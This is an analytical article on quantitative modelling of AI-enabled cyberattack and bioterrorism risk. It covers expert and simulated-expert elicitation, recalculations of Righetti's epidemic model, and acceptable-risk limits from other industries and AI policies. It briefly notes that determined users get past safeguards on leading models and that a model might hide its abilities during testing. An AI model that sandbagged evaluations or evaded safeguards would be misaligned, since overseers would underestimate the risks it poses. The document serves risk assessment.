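If an expert thinks there are most likely 10 groups of attackers, but possibly as few as 0 or as many as 60, the mean is 16.7. If the expert lowers the maximum to 20 and keeps the best guess at 10, the mean falls to 10. An expert can therefore reduce the estimated risk by 40% by becoming more confident. This effect influenced some of the results.

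### Results for cyberattacks

The nine human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware attacks on small businesses. Murray and colleagues also used simulated experts for all nine scenarios, by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They compared the baseline with two levels of AI: the best available in October 2025, and a hypothetical model able to solve the hardest tasks they had selected from both benchmarks.

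With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and they rose further with the more capable model. The largest proportional increase from the AI of October 2025 was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts' responses described AI as already helping with researching victims and writing personalised emails. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimate depends mainly on Claude's existing assumptions about AI and phishing.

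The simulated experts estimated that the AI of October 2025 would reduce losses from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large businesses. They explained that unreliable tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages as described above, so at least part of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact of the method.

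None of the four main quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Within the attacks, AI tended to help most with getting into a system, running malicious software there, and carrying out the final damaging step. The pattern varied too much between scenarios for a general rule, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

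The table gives some of the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses, with the most likely value followed by a 90% range. The baseline figures come from the researchers.

| Quantity | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% (50 to 80%) | 70% (45 to 86%) | 71% (46 to 89%) |
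| Chance of encrypting data and blocking recovery | 80% (60 to 90%) | 82% (69 to 93%) | 84% (69 to 95%) |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% (15 to 50%) | 34% (12 to 63%) | 30% (12 to 62%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty. The most likely number of groups rises by a fifth with the AI of October 2025, but the top of the range is about 15 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using them to compare scenarios or set priorities. That seems right for network defenders deciding which step to protect first, but it is less helpful to a developer who needs to know whether expected harm has crossed a limit.

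### Simulated experts compared with people

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage differed much more, and were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, if two of them are each 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of 11. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

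The simulated experts also differed from the human experts in ways that make them harder to trust. Their estimates agreed more closely, perhaps because all five were the same language model. They sometimes estimated that an AI model able to solve a harder task would be less useful to criminals, although Murray and colleagues had told them that it could solve all the easier tasks too. The human experts became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, but the simulated experts showed no such pattern. The human response makes more sense, since nobody had yet seen an AI model at the highest level of capability.

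All of this measures agreement rather than accuracy. Nobody knows the true effect of AI on ransomware losses, and nine volunteers could all be wrong. In an earlier experiment that SaferAI's researchers describe, the simulated experts' estimates closely matched those of one group of human experts but not those of another. A cybersecurity specialist also checked all the simulated estimates in the nine scenarios for implausible values. This would catch obvious mistakes but not a consistent tendency to guess low.

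Simulated experts are still attractive because they can produce thousands of estimates quickly, while a single scenario can take people who understand both AI and cybersecurity up to a month of part-time work. For now, they seem most useful for identifying which quantities matter, so that human experts can focus on those. They are least reliable on the number and scale of attacks, where an error directly changes the total.

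### Many narrow judgements or one broad one

Splitting a difficult question into easier ones and multiplying the answers can turn small, consistent errors into large ones, so it doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. If an attack has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the attacker succeeds 10.7% of the time. An expert who puts every step at 70% will conclude that the attacker succeeds 2.8% of the time, just over a quarter of the true figure, even though none of the ten judgements looks unreasonable.

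Errors in different directions partly cancel out. When an analyst multiplies ten estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.6 if the errors are independent, and about 58 if they all point the same way. Someone who could judge the product directly to within a factor of three would do better in either case.

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same people estimate every quantity from the same benchmarks. If a test underestimates an AI model's abilities, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the model hid them, every estimate that uses the result will be too low. SaferAI's researchers expect that this source of error would outweigh all the others if they added it to their risk models.

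Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer unless each one assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. For example, half of the people attempting a five-step attack might be skilled, with a 90% chance of completing each step, and the other half unskilled, with a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, which gives 3.1% when multiplied across all five steps. But the true success rate is 29.5%, because skilled attackers usually complete all five. After the first step, nine out of ten remaining attackers are skilled, so the correct probability for the second step is 82%, and it approaches 90% after that.

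Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake in principle by asking experts to assume success at the previous step. In practice, the experts have to work out in their heads what kind of attacker would have got that far. They also have to give one figure for a step that an attacker may repeat several times, such as moving from one machine to the next. The method also treats the main quantities as independent, although a higher chance of success would probably attract more criminals.

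Splitting a question can also leave out ways an attack could succeed. An expert who estimates the overall chance that a state will break into a network can draw on a general sense of how often states succeed, including by methods nobody has listed. Estimates built only from listed routes miss those methods, and SaferAI's models make no allowance for them. Two experts may also imagine different methods when estimating the same step, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen. SaferAI's researchers make these points and advise against splitting a step when there are good data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

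But narrow questions are easier to connect to evidence. A benchmark may provide useful evidence about a model's ability to find software flaws, but very little about total losses from crime. Narrow estimates also show where people disagree. In the ransomware study, the experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the step-by-step probabilities, which is where the objection about long chains would predict trouble. Those three were the broadest judgements they had to make. This is only weak evidence for splitting questions, because a probability can't exceed 100% and so leaves less room for disagreement.

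Murray and colleagues compare human with simulated experts, but they don't compare step-by-step estimates with overall ones. To do that fairly, researchers would ask one group of experts to estimate total losses and another to estimate each quantity in the model, then check both against what happened. Until someone does this for AI risks, it is safer to collect both kinds of estimate. If they differ by a factor of ten, either the model leaves something out or the analysts have a reason to doubt the overall estimate.

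SaferAI's researchers are more optimistic, and believe that ranges and simulations let them make claims about total risk with high confidence. But a simulation only carries forward the uncertainty that the experts report. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they took disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some of the experts were probably too confident, which simulation would not correct.

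*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* discusses a coarser alternative by Wisakanto and colleagues, who multiply just three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. They express likelihoods in bands on a scale spanning orders of magnitude. This coarseness may more accurately reflect what anyone knows about the rarest catastrophes, but the approach would not help a company decide which step of an attack to defend against, or show that an AI model had increased a risk by half.

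### How much modelling would be extensive

Nine scenarios are 1.6% of the 560 combinations in SaferAI's example. Nine experts each giving 50 sets of estimates per round produce 900 sets over two rounds for one scenario. If only one combination in ten were worth modelling, cyberattacks alone would require 56 scenarios and about 50,000 sets of estimates. Bioterrorism, manipulation and loss of control would each need their own models.

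Different AI models and safeguards multiply the number of cases again. Suppose a developer offers four models and wants to know the risk from each when its safeguards work, when users get around them, and when someone steals the weights. That makes 12 versions of every scenario, or 672 in total. The benchmark mapping avoids most of this work because the experts estimate the effect of a level of ability rather than a particular model. Analysts could account for safeguards by adding one more quantity, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If AI would raise expected losses from $102 million to $300 million, but only 20% of attackers could get around the safeguards, the expected losses would be about $142 million, assuming those attackers are otherwise typical. Murray and colleagues instead assumed that every attacker had full access, because determined users could still get past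 the safeguards on leading models.

Adding up the risks from each scenario would not reliably give the total risk, even if the set of scenarios were complete. Criminals may use passwords stolen in one scenario to break into a network in another, so an analyst who adds the two could count the same damage twice. Ziosi and colleagues describe such connections as one of the main unsolved problems in modelling AI risk. They also note that safety frameworks usually judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to decide whether the total is acceptable.

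If a new model's benchmark score falls within the range that the experts considered, analysts can look up the new risk estimate in minutes. But if the model can solve even the hardest task, they need a harder benchmark and a new round of elicitation. On Cybench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of the tasks in February 2025, and by October the best score was about 55%. At that pace, AI models would have solved every task by around August 2026, so the experts' estimates would have lasted less than a year. OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical for cyberattacks suggests that the top of the scale is out of date.

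The baseline can go out of date even if no new AI model is released. According to one survey that Murray and colleagues used, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. A fall of that size could hide a doubling caused by AI, and a similar rise could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

This also makes the predictions difficult, but not impossible, to check. One of the ransomware models predicts that groups will carry out many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and SaferAI's researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. They also plan to publish predictions before uplift trials. A trial would test the estimates for individual steps more cleanly than crime statistics can, but it would not test the estimated number of attackers or attempts.

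## A worked conversion: from laboratory uplift to expected deaths

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so bioterrorism risk can't be estimated from records like the crime statistics behind the ransomware estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, estimates how much more likely such an epidemic would become if AI taught many more science graduates to make a virus.

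The estimate covers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who aren't acting for a state or terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could make more difference to them. He leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so his result is closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI.

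The calculation multiplies six quantities:

Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness to try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. He counts only those who could afford the equipment, which might cost $10,000 to $100,000. The table gives his estimates, with 90% credible intervals for the values without AI.

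| Quantity | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000 to 400,000) | 20 million (10 to 40 million) | 200 million (100 to 400 million) |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% (5 to 50%) | 1% (0.1 to 4%) | 0.1% (0.005 to 0.2%) |
| The same, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | 65% (40 to 100%) | 26% (10 to 70%) | 26% (10 to 70%) |
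| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 (0.03 to 3) | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.3) |
| The same, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

For all three groups, he estimates a 20% chance (10 to 40%) that a released virus causes an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths (100,000 to 10 million) if it does.

The strength of the evidence for these numbers varies a great deal. The number of people comes from education and income statistics, and the death toll from the history of natural pandemics. Righetti had much less evidence for the chance of laboratory success. Some of the specialists he interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. The chance of an epidemic combines a 40% chance that any known design could spread widely, a 50% chance that the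 attacker picks one that can, and an 80% chance that it then takes off. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds up to 20%.

In the scenario with AI, a system passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months by 10 percentage points. Judges appointed by the US national security community also give attack plans written with its help an average of 7 out of 9, whereas teams using only the internet scored 3.5 in 2023. Righetti estimates that if nobody added safeguards to such a system, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

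### Redoing the multiplication

Without AI, the expected number of capable attackers with biology doctorates is:

150,000 × 20% × 65% × 0.3 per million ≈ 0.0059 per year

That is about one every 170 years. The same calculation for the other groups gives the following yearly probabilities.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by a biology PhD | 0.59% | 1.17% |
| Attack by a science graduate | 0.16% | 3.43% |
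| Attack by someone else | 0.05% | 1.04% |
| Any attack | 0.79% | 5.64% |
| Epidemic (20% of attacks) | 0.16% | 1.13% |

This is close to the published result, but only if the operational figures are success rates. In his summary tables, Righetti instead labels them as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", and the first table gives 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other groups. The probability would rise from 0.17% to 2.4% if those were failure rates, and to 1.4% if they were success rates.

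Righetti's chapter on this parameter lists 65% and 26% as rates of success, and explains that PhDs do better because they can give more plausible reasons for what they are doing. The summary's label is therefore reversed. The chapter also mentions raising the novices' rate to 50%, which would give 2.0% with AI, but 26% fits the published result much better.

Only about a third of the increase comes from what the trial would measure. If the 10-point gain among science graduates were the only change, the probability would rise from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI this capable would double the PhDs' success rate, multiply other people's by ten, and double the share of graduates and others willing to try. These are reasonable guesses, but a trial with science graduates can't test them.

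Righetti expects the planning help to improve people's chances outside the laboratory. But AI would also get less able people through the laboratory stage, and they would be more likely to make mistakes elsewhere. He assumes that these effects cancel out and leaves the success rate outside the laboratory unchanged, so the calculation can't show how much of the danger comes from planning help.

Adding the full 10 points to the graduates' success rate may also be too much. Participants in the trial would have money, a laboratory and an incentive to keep going for three months. Righetti estimates that only 32% of would-be attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three, and 8% for a year. If AI raised the success rate by 10 points only for that 32%, the overall rate would rise by about 3 points. But the most persistent people might gain more than 10 points, because they would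 have longer to use AI.

### Why the published death tolls are lower

Multiplying the probabilities in the last table by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it, twice the published figures. The published figures are lower because Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation and reported the median result.

The median of a quantity with a long upper tail can be far below its average. Righetti's range for deaths per epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If it follows a lognormal curve, the median is 1 million, which is ten times the low end and a tenth of the high end, and the average is about 2.7 million. His 2.5 million is therefore close to the average. Using the median instead gives about 1,600 deaths without AI and 11,000 with it, much nearer to the published 2,000 and 14,000.

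The published figures are called expected deaths, but an expected value is an average. Suppose a parameter is equally likely to be 0.03, 0.3 or 3. The median is 0.3, but the average is 1.11, because the highest value contributes far more than the others. Someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards should use the average, since preventing rare disasters is a large part of the safeguards' purpose.

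If the published ranges for deaths are also roughly lognormal, the averages are about 8,000 a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 that Righetti reports and values at about $100 billion. The higher figure is rough because it depends heavily on the extreme cases, which we know least about. But using averages instead of medians raises the estimate by a factor of about four, even with the same parameters.

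The same issue affects Righetti's second scenario, in which AI also helps discover new viruses. He raises the chance of an epidemic to 30% and the death toll to 10 million, with a range up to 100 million. The published median is 52,000 deaths a year, but multiplying the point estimates gives about 170,000.

### Running the calculation backwards

A developer could also start with an amount of harm and work out how much uplift would cause it. Take 1,000 extra expected deaths a year, chosen only as an example. If AI changes nothing except science graduates' success in the laboratory, the relationship is:

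Extra deaths per year = 20 million × 26% × 0.03 per million × 20% × 2.5 million × uplift = 78,000 × uplift

An uplift of 10 percentage points adds 7,800 deaths, and 1.3 points is enough to add 1,000. The next table shows how that 1.3-point threshold changes when one estimate moves across its 90% interval and the others stay the same.

| Estimate that changes | From low to high | Uplift that adds 1,000 deaths a year |
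|---|---|---|
| Number of science graduates | 10 to 40 million | 2.6 to 0.6 points |
| Operational success | 10 to 70% | 3.3 to 0.5 points |
| Willingness to try, per million | 0.003 to 0.3 | 13 to 0.13 points |
| Chance of an epidemic | 10 to 40% | 2.6 to 0.6 points |
| Deaths per epidemic | 0.1 to 10 million | 32 to 0.3 points |

If all five vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, the 90% range runs from about 0.1 points to more than 100. An uplift at the low end would be enough even though no practical trial could detect it. At the high end, even AI that enabled every science graduate in the world to make a virus would not be enough.

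A developer who cares about expected deaths can still choose a threshold by averaging over the uncertainty, which gives about 0.3 points. This is lower than 1.3 because the average includes cases in which many people would try or an epidemic would be exceptionally deadly. Greater uncertainty about these quantities can therefore be a reason for a stricter threshold.

Measuring such a small uplift would be very hard. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2.3% would take about 1,500 people per arm, by the trial formula used earlier. Even the rise from 1% to 11% in Righetti's scenario would take about 85 per arm, and the trial he describes has 100 participants in total.

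### How many people would try

Willingness to try is one of the two most uncertain estimates, and the harder one to check. Righetti counts someone as trying if they spend at least a month in a given year on making a virus to cause an epidemic. His rates imply about 2.6 such people a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in 30 years. By comparison, a database he consulted records 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins, and not all of them would have wanted an epidemic.

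For science graduates, he derives a rate of about 0.01 per million a year from the database. He compares this with plots to assassinate US presidents, of which he counts 32 since the Second World War. In the main chapter, he puts the rate at 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, but in the appendix he puts it at one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, because an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years. The rate is therefore about 0.002 per million, roughly 40 times lower than the chapter's figure.

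This matters because his final estimate of 0.03 lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The appendix gives a different estimate of about one person in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million. Its whole 90% range, from 0.0002 to 0.02, is below the value he uses in the calculation.

The recorded numbers may also be too low, because police may foil plots without publicising them and would-be attackers may give up before anyone notices. For one toxin, public records show about 0.3 cases a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was above 10. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a low past rate doesn't guarantee a low future one. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

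The rarity of attacks by trained biologists provides another check. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that someone with the skills to use a bioweapon doesn't necessarily want to. Some forecasters suggested that 100 per million biology PhDs would try each year, which would mean about two capable attackers a year. The rarity of attacks is good evidence against estimates that high. But at Righetti's rate of 0.3 per million, a capable attacker would appear only once in 170 years, so a few decades without an attack can't show whether the true rate is 0.3 or 0.03 per million.

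The table shows what different assumptions do to the yearly probability of an epidemic.

| Assumption about willingness to try | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's rates | 0.16% | 1.13% |
| The same, but AI makes nobody more willing | 0.16% | 0.68% |
| The appendix's 0.001 per million for everyone except PhDs, doubled by AI | 0.12% | 0.28% |
| Ten times Righetti's rates for everyone except PhDs | 0.53% | 9.2% |
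| Righetti's rates, rising in proportion to each group's success in the laboratory | 0.16% | 5.3% |

With the appendix's rate, AI roughly doubles the probability instead of multiplying it by seven, and most of the increase comes from PhDs. A developer using that rate might worry less about novices and more about how much its AI helps people who are already skilled.

### Attackers who adapt

The last row of the table reflects a more basic objection, that people decide whether and how to attack partly based on their chances of success. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), by a committee of the US National Academies, criticised the department for treating terrorists' choices too much like random failures. An engineer can assign a probability to a valve's failure because the valve doesn't respond to the safety measures around it, whereas a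 terrorist can look at the defences and choose a different weapon or target.

Suppose an attacker has two routes, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with 20%. An analyst who assumes the attacker is equally likely to choose either puts the overall chance at 25%. If a new defence cuts the first route to 5%, the analyst's estimate halves to 12.5%. But if the attacker always picks the better route, the chance of success only falls from 30% to 20%, so the defence achieves less than the analyst thinks. The same mistake can make the effect of AI look too small. If there is no new defence and AI raises the second route to 60%, the analyst's estimate rises from 25% to 45%, while the attacker switches routes and the actual chance rises from 30% to 60%.

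Righetti allows for some adaptation by doubling the willingness of graduates and others to try. He recognises that the link between chance of success and willingness could matter a great deal, since a person with a 20% chance of success after three months is more likely to try than one with a 1% chance after a year. When he raises graduates' laboratory success to about 10% and their willingness to 1 per million, median deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Either change alone has a much smaller effect. He suggests that later work could link the two quantities formally.

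He defends a simple calculation on the grounds that people can see the assumptions and replace them with their own, and he published an interactive version so that they can do this. Someone who thinks that attackers adapt strongly can enter a higher value for attackers' willingness to try, and others can see that this is where they disagree. This is a good answer to the charge that numbers hide uncertainty. It is less convincing if a developer uses the calculation to decide which safeguard to buy, because the safeguard itself may change what attackers do.

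### What experts and forecasters estimated

Righetti asked 11 people to review a draft and enter their own estimates. Six were specialists, chosen to represent different published views, and five were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their median estimate of the probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year without AI to 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

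These medians are a little lower than Righetti's, but the agreement only weakly supports his estimates because the reviewers had read them and his reasoning first. The reviewers also disagreed widely with one another, and for some quantities two reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. Among the specialists alone, the median probability tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, while median deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These medians needn't be consistent with one another, since the middle answer to each question can come from a different person.

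The Forecasting Research Institute ran a separate and larger survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

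This fivefold rise is similar to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two estimates are for different events. The survey set a higher death toll, wasn't limited to lone attackers, and included different AI capabilities in its scenario. The participants hadn't seen Righetti's numbers, which makes their estimates a more useful check than his reviewers'. But he had used some of their answers to set his parameters, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

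The institute also tested how much a laboratory trial changes people's estimates of risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results of Active Site's 153-novice trial were known, and surveyed 65 of them again afterwards. Most had expected AI to help the novices much more than it did. After learning the results, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

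Parry and colleagues then asked what the forecasters would think if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the estimated risk. Righetti's calculation gives a similar result. If AI makes science graduates five times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, the yearly probability rises from 0.16% to only 0.28%, because PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI.

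The virologists were the least accurate about the trial. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, compared with actual rates of 6.6% and 5.2%. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, but the virologists' error is some reason to be cautious about the laboratory success rates in Righetti's calculation, which rely partly on specialists' judgement. If specialists generally overestimate novices, his 1% may be too high.

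The forecasters could now be underestimating how much future AI will help novices. After seeing the results, they expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected in the near term.

### How much hands-on skill matters

The low success rates for novices are based on the assumption that making a virus takes tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give this too much weight. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also found that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on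 producing a live virus when questioned. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do difficult technical work, but we can't tell from one success how many others would fail. A novice also needs more than accurate instructions. In Active Site's trial, nearly everyone with AI failed to complete the three core tasks, even though the models were newer than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested.

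However, the trial doesn't refute Brent and McKelvey, because they are concerned with motivated people and the trial gave its participants only eight weeks. In the forecasts that Righetti used, the few science graduates who would persist for at least a year account for 63% of the group's total chance of success. A short trial could therefore miss most of the people who would eventually succeed.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, the present danger is higher than Righetti estimates, but a future AI model might add less to it. If 10% of science graduates could already do the laboratory work, Righetti's estimate of the yearly probability without further help from AI would be 0.44% instead of 0.16%. An AI model that raised the share of graduates to 11% would increase that probability only to 0.47%.

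## How much added risk is acceptable, and who decides

A developer with a perfect estimate of an increase in risk would still not know whether the increase is meaningful. Righetti estimates that capable AI without safeguards would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Of two people who accept both figures, one could want the strongest safeguards available and the other could think the AI's medical benefits justify the risk. The earlier calculation that worked backwards from deaths to uplift did not settle this question either, because its limit of 1,000 extra deaths a year was arbitrary.

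More research can improve the estimate, but somebody still has to choose the limit. Regulators of other dangerous activities have done this for decades.

### Limits in other fields

Koessler and colleagues collected most of the limits below. The first is a benchmark that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
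| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
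| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in 1 billion per year, acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |

The total risk a limit allows depends on its units as well as its number. If airliners flew 50 million hours a year, a one-in-a-billion chance per hour would mean one such failure about every 20 years. The United States has a little over 90 reactors, so if each only just met the benchmark, core damage would happen somewhere in the country about once a century.

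Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material in. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore also has safety goals, adopted in 1986, for harm to people. For someone living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. Engineers use core damage as a stand-in for deaths because it is easier to calculate, much as AI developers use capability thresholds. Unlike those developers, the Commission has stated the limit on harm behind its stand-in.

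Some regulators set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce. If a risk falls between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. A few looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and very few weighed costs and benefits systematically. Many regulators set the acceptable risk of an individual's death at 1 in 1 million per year, but they agree much less about disasters. In one survey, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion. An AI developer who wanted to know how much risk of such an accident society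 accepts would therefore find answers that differ by a factor of 100,000.

The UK's National Risk Register also attaches numbers to disasters, but it does so to help officials decide what to prepare for. The 2023 edition sorts emergencies into five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, over two years for malicious attacks and five years for everything else. The highest of its five bands for deaths starts above 1,000. A model that added 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of an attack would add about 0.2 percentage points over two years, which is the whole width of the lowest likelihood band. However, an emergency can be in a high band without anyone considering it acceptable.

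### A proposal to borrow these limits for AI

In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed using limits like these to decide which safeguards an AI model needs. They started from Anthropic's original policy, which sorted models into safety levels. They suggested that a model should reach the fourth level when its added risk of an event killing at least 1,000 people exceeded the maximum that other industries tolerate. In the survey they used, that maximum ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. The threshold for the third level would be 100 times lower than the one a company chose for the fourth.

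Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of such a catastrophe, or one extra catastrophe every 1,000 years. That is 1,000 times the most lenient threshold for the third level. It is also ten times the most lenient threshold for the fourth level and 10 million times the strictest, so the model would need fourth-level safeguards wherever in that range the company set its limit. The safeguards would have to prevent 90% of the added risk to bring it down to 1 in 10,000, and 99.9% to bring it down to 1 in 1 million.

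Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommend proportionally lower limits for larger disasters. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths, it would be 1 in 10 million for a million deaths, and the risk from the model in the example would be 10,000 times that limit. Some regulators lower their limits more steeply. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents falls a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths.

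These limits are also too low to check with a trial. Under Righetti's estimates, AI would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an epidemic if it raised science graduates' success rate in the laboratory by 0.32 percentage points and changed nothing else. By the trial formula used earlier, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.32% would take more than 17,000 people per arm. A developer that adopted even the most lenient limit would need a risk model to know whether it had complied.

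Other industries generally apply these limits to a plant or aircraft with its safety systems working, and an operator that exceeds the maximum must reduce the risk or stop. Anderson-Samways and colleagues instead apply them to a model before it has safeguards, to decide which safeguards it needs. That is a reasonable way to sort models, but the company would still need a limit for the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

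Anderson-Samways and colleagues prefer a limit on absolute added risk to a comparison with the risk from other sources. Anthropic had tentatively defined its fourth level for misuse as the point when AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. One estimate put the yearly chance of a bioweapon disaster killing at least 1,000 people above 1% without AI, so AI might have to add another percentage point to reach the threshold. If the risk without AI rose to 10%, AI could add 10 percentage points before anyone had to act. They also worry that companies would choose the baseline estimate that suited them.

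The first objection is convincing, but an absolute limit doesn't prevent companies from choosing convenient estimates. In Righetti's calculation, a company could cut its estimate of the added risk by 90% just by assuming that a tenth as many people would try to cause an epidemic. Anderson-Samways and colleagues call their figures very tentative and want a government or industry body to set standard ones. That body would have to standardise the main assumptions as well as the limit.

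### Definitions of catastrophe in company policy and law

Existing policies and laws contain numbers too, but most of them describe how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. OpenAI has two such definitions. Its older Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. In May 2026, the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with California and EU law. The new framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI says the older framework may define catastrophe differently because the company uses it to manage the most serious risks, including in ways that go beyond the law.

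The lower figures come from California's SB 53, though that law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

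| Document | People harmed | Damage | Words without a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "meaningful", "sufficiently minimize" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | "foreseeable and material", "acceptable levels" |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "foreseeable and material", "materially contribute" |
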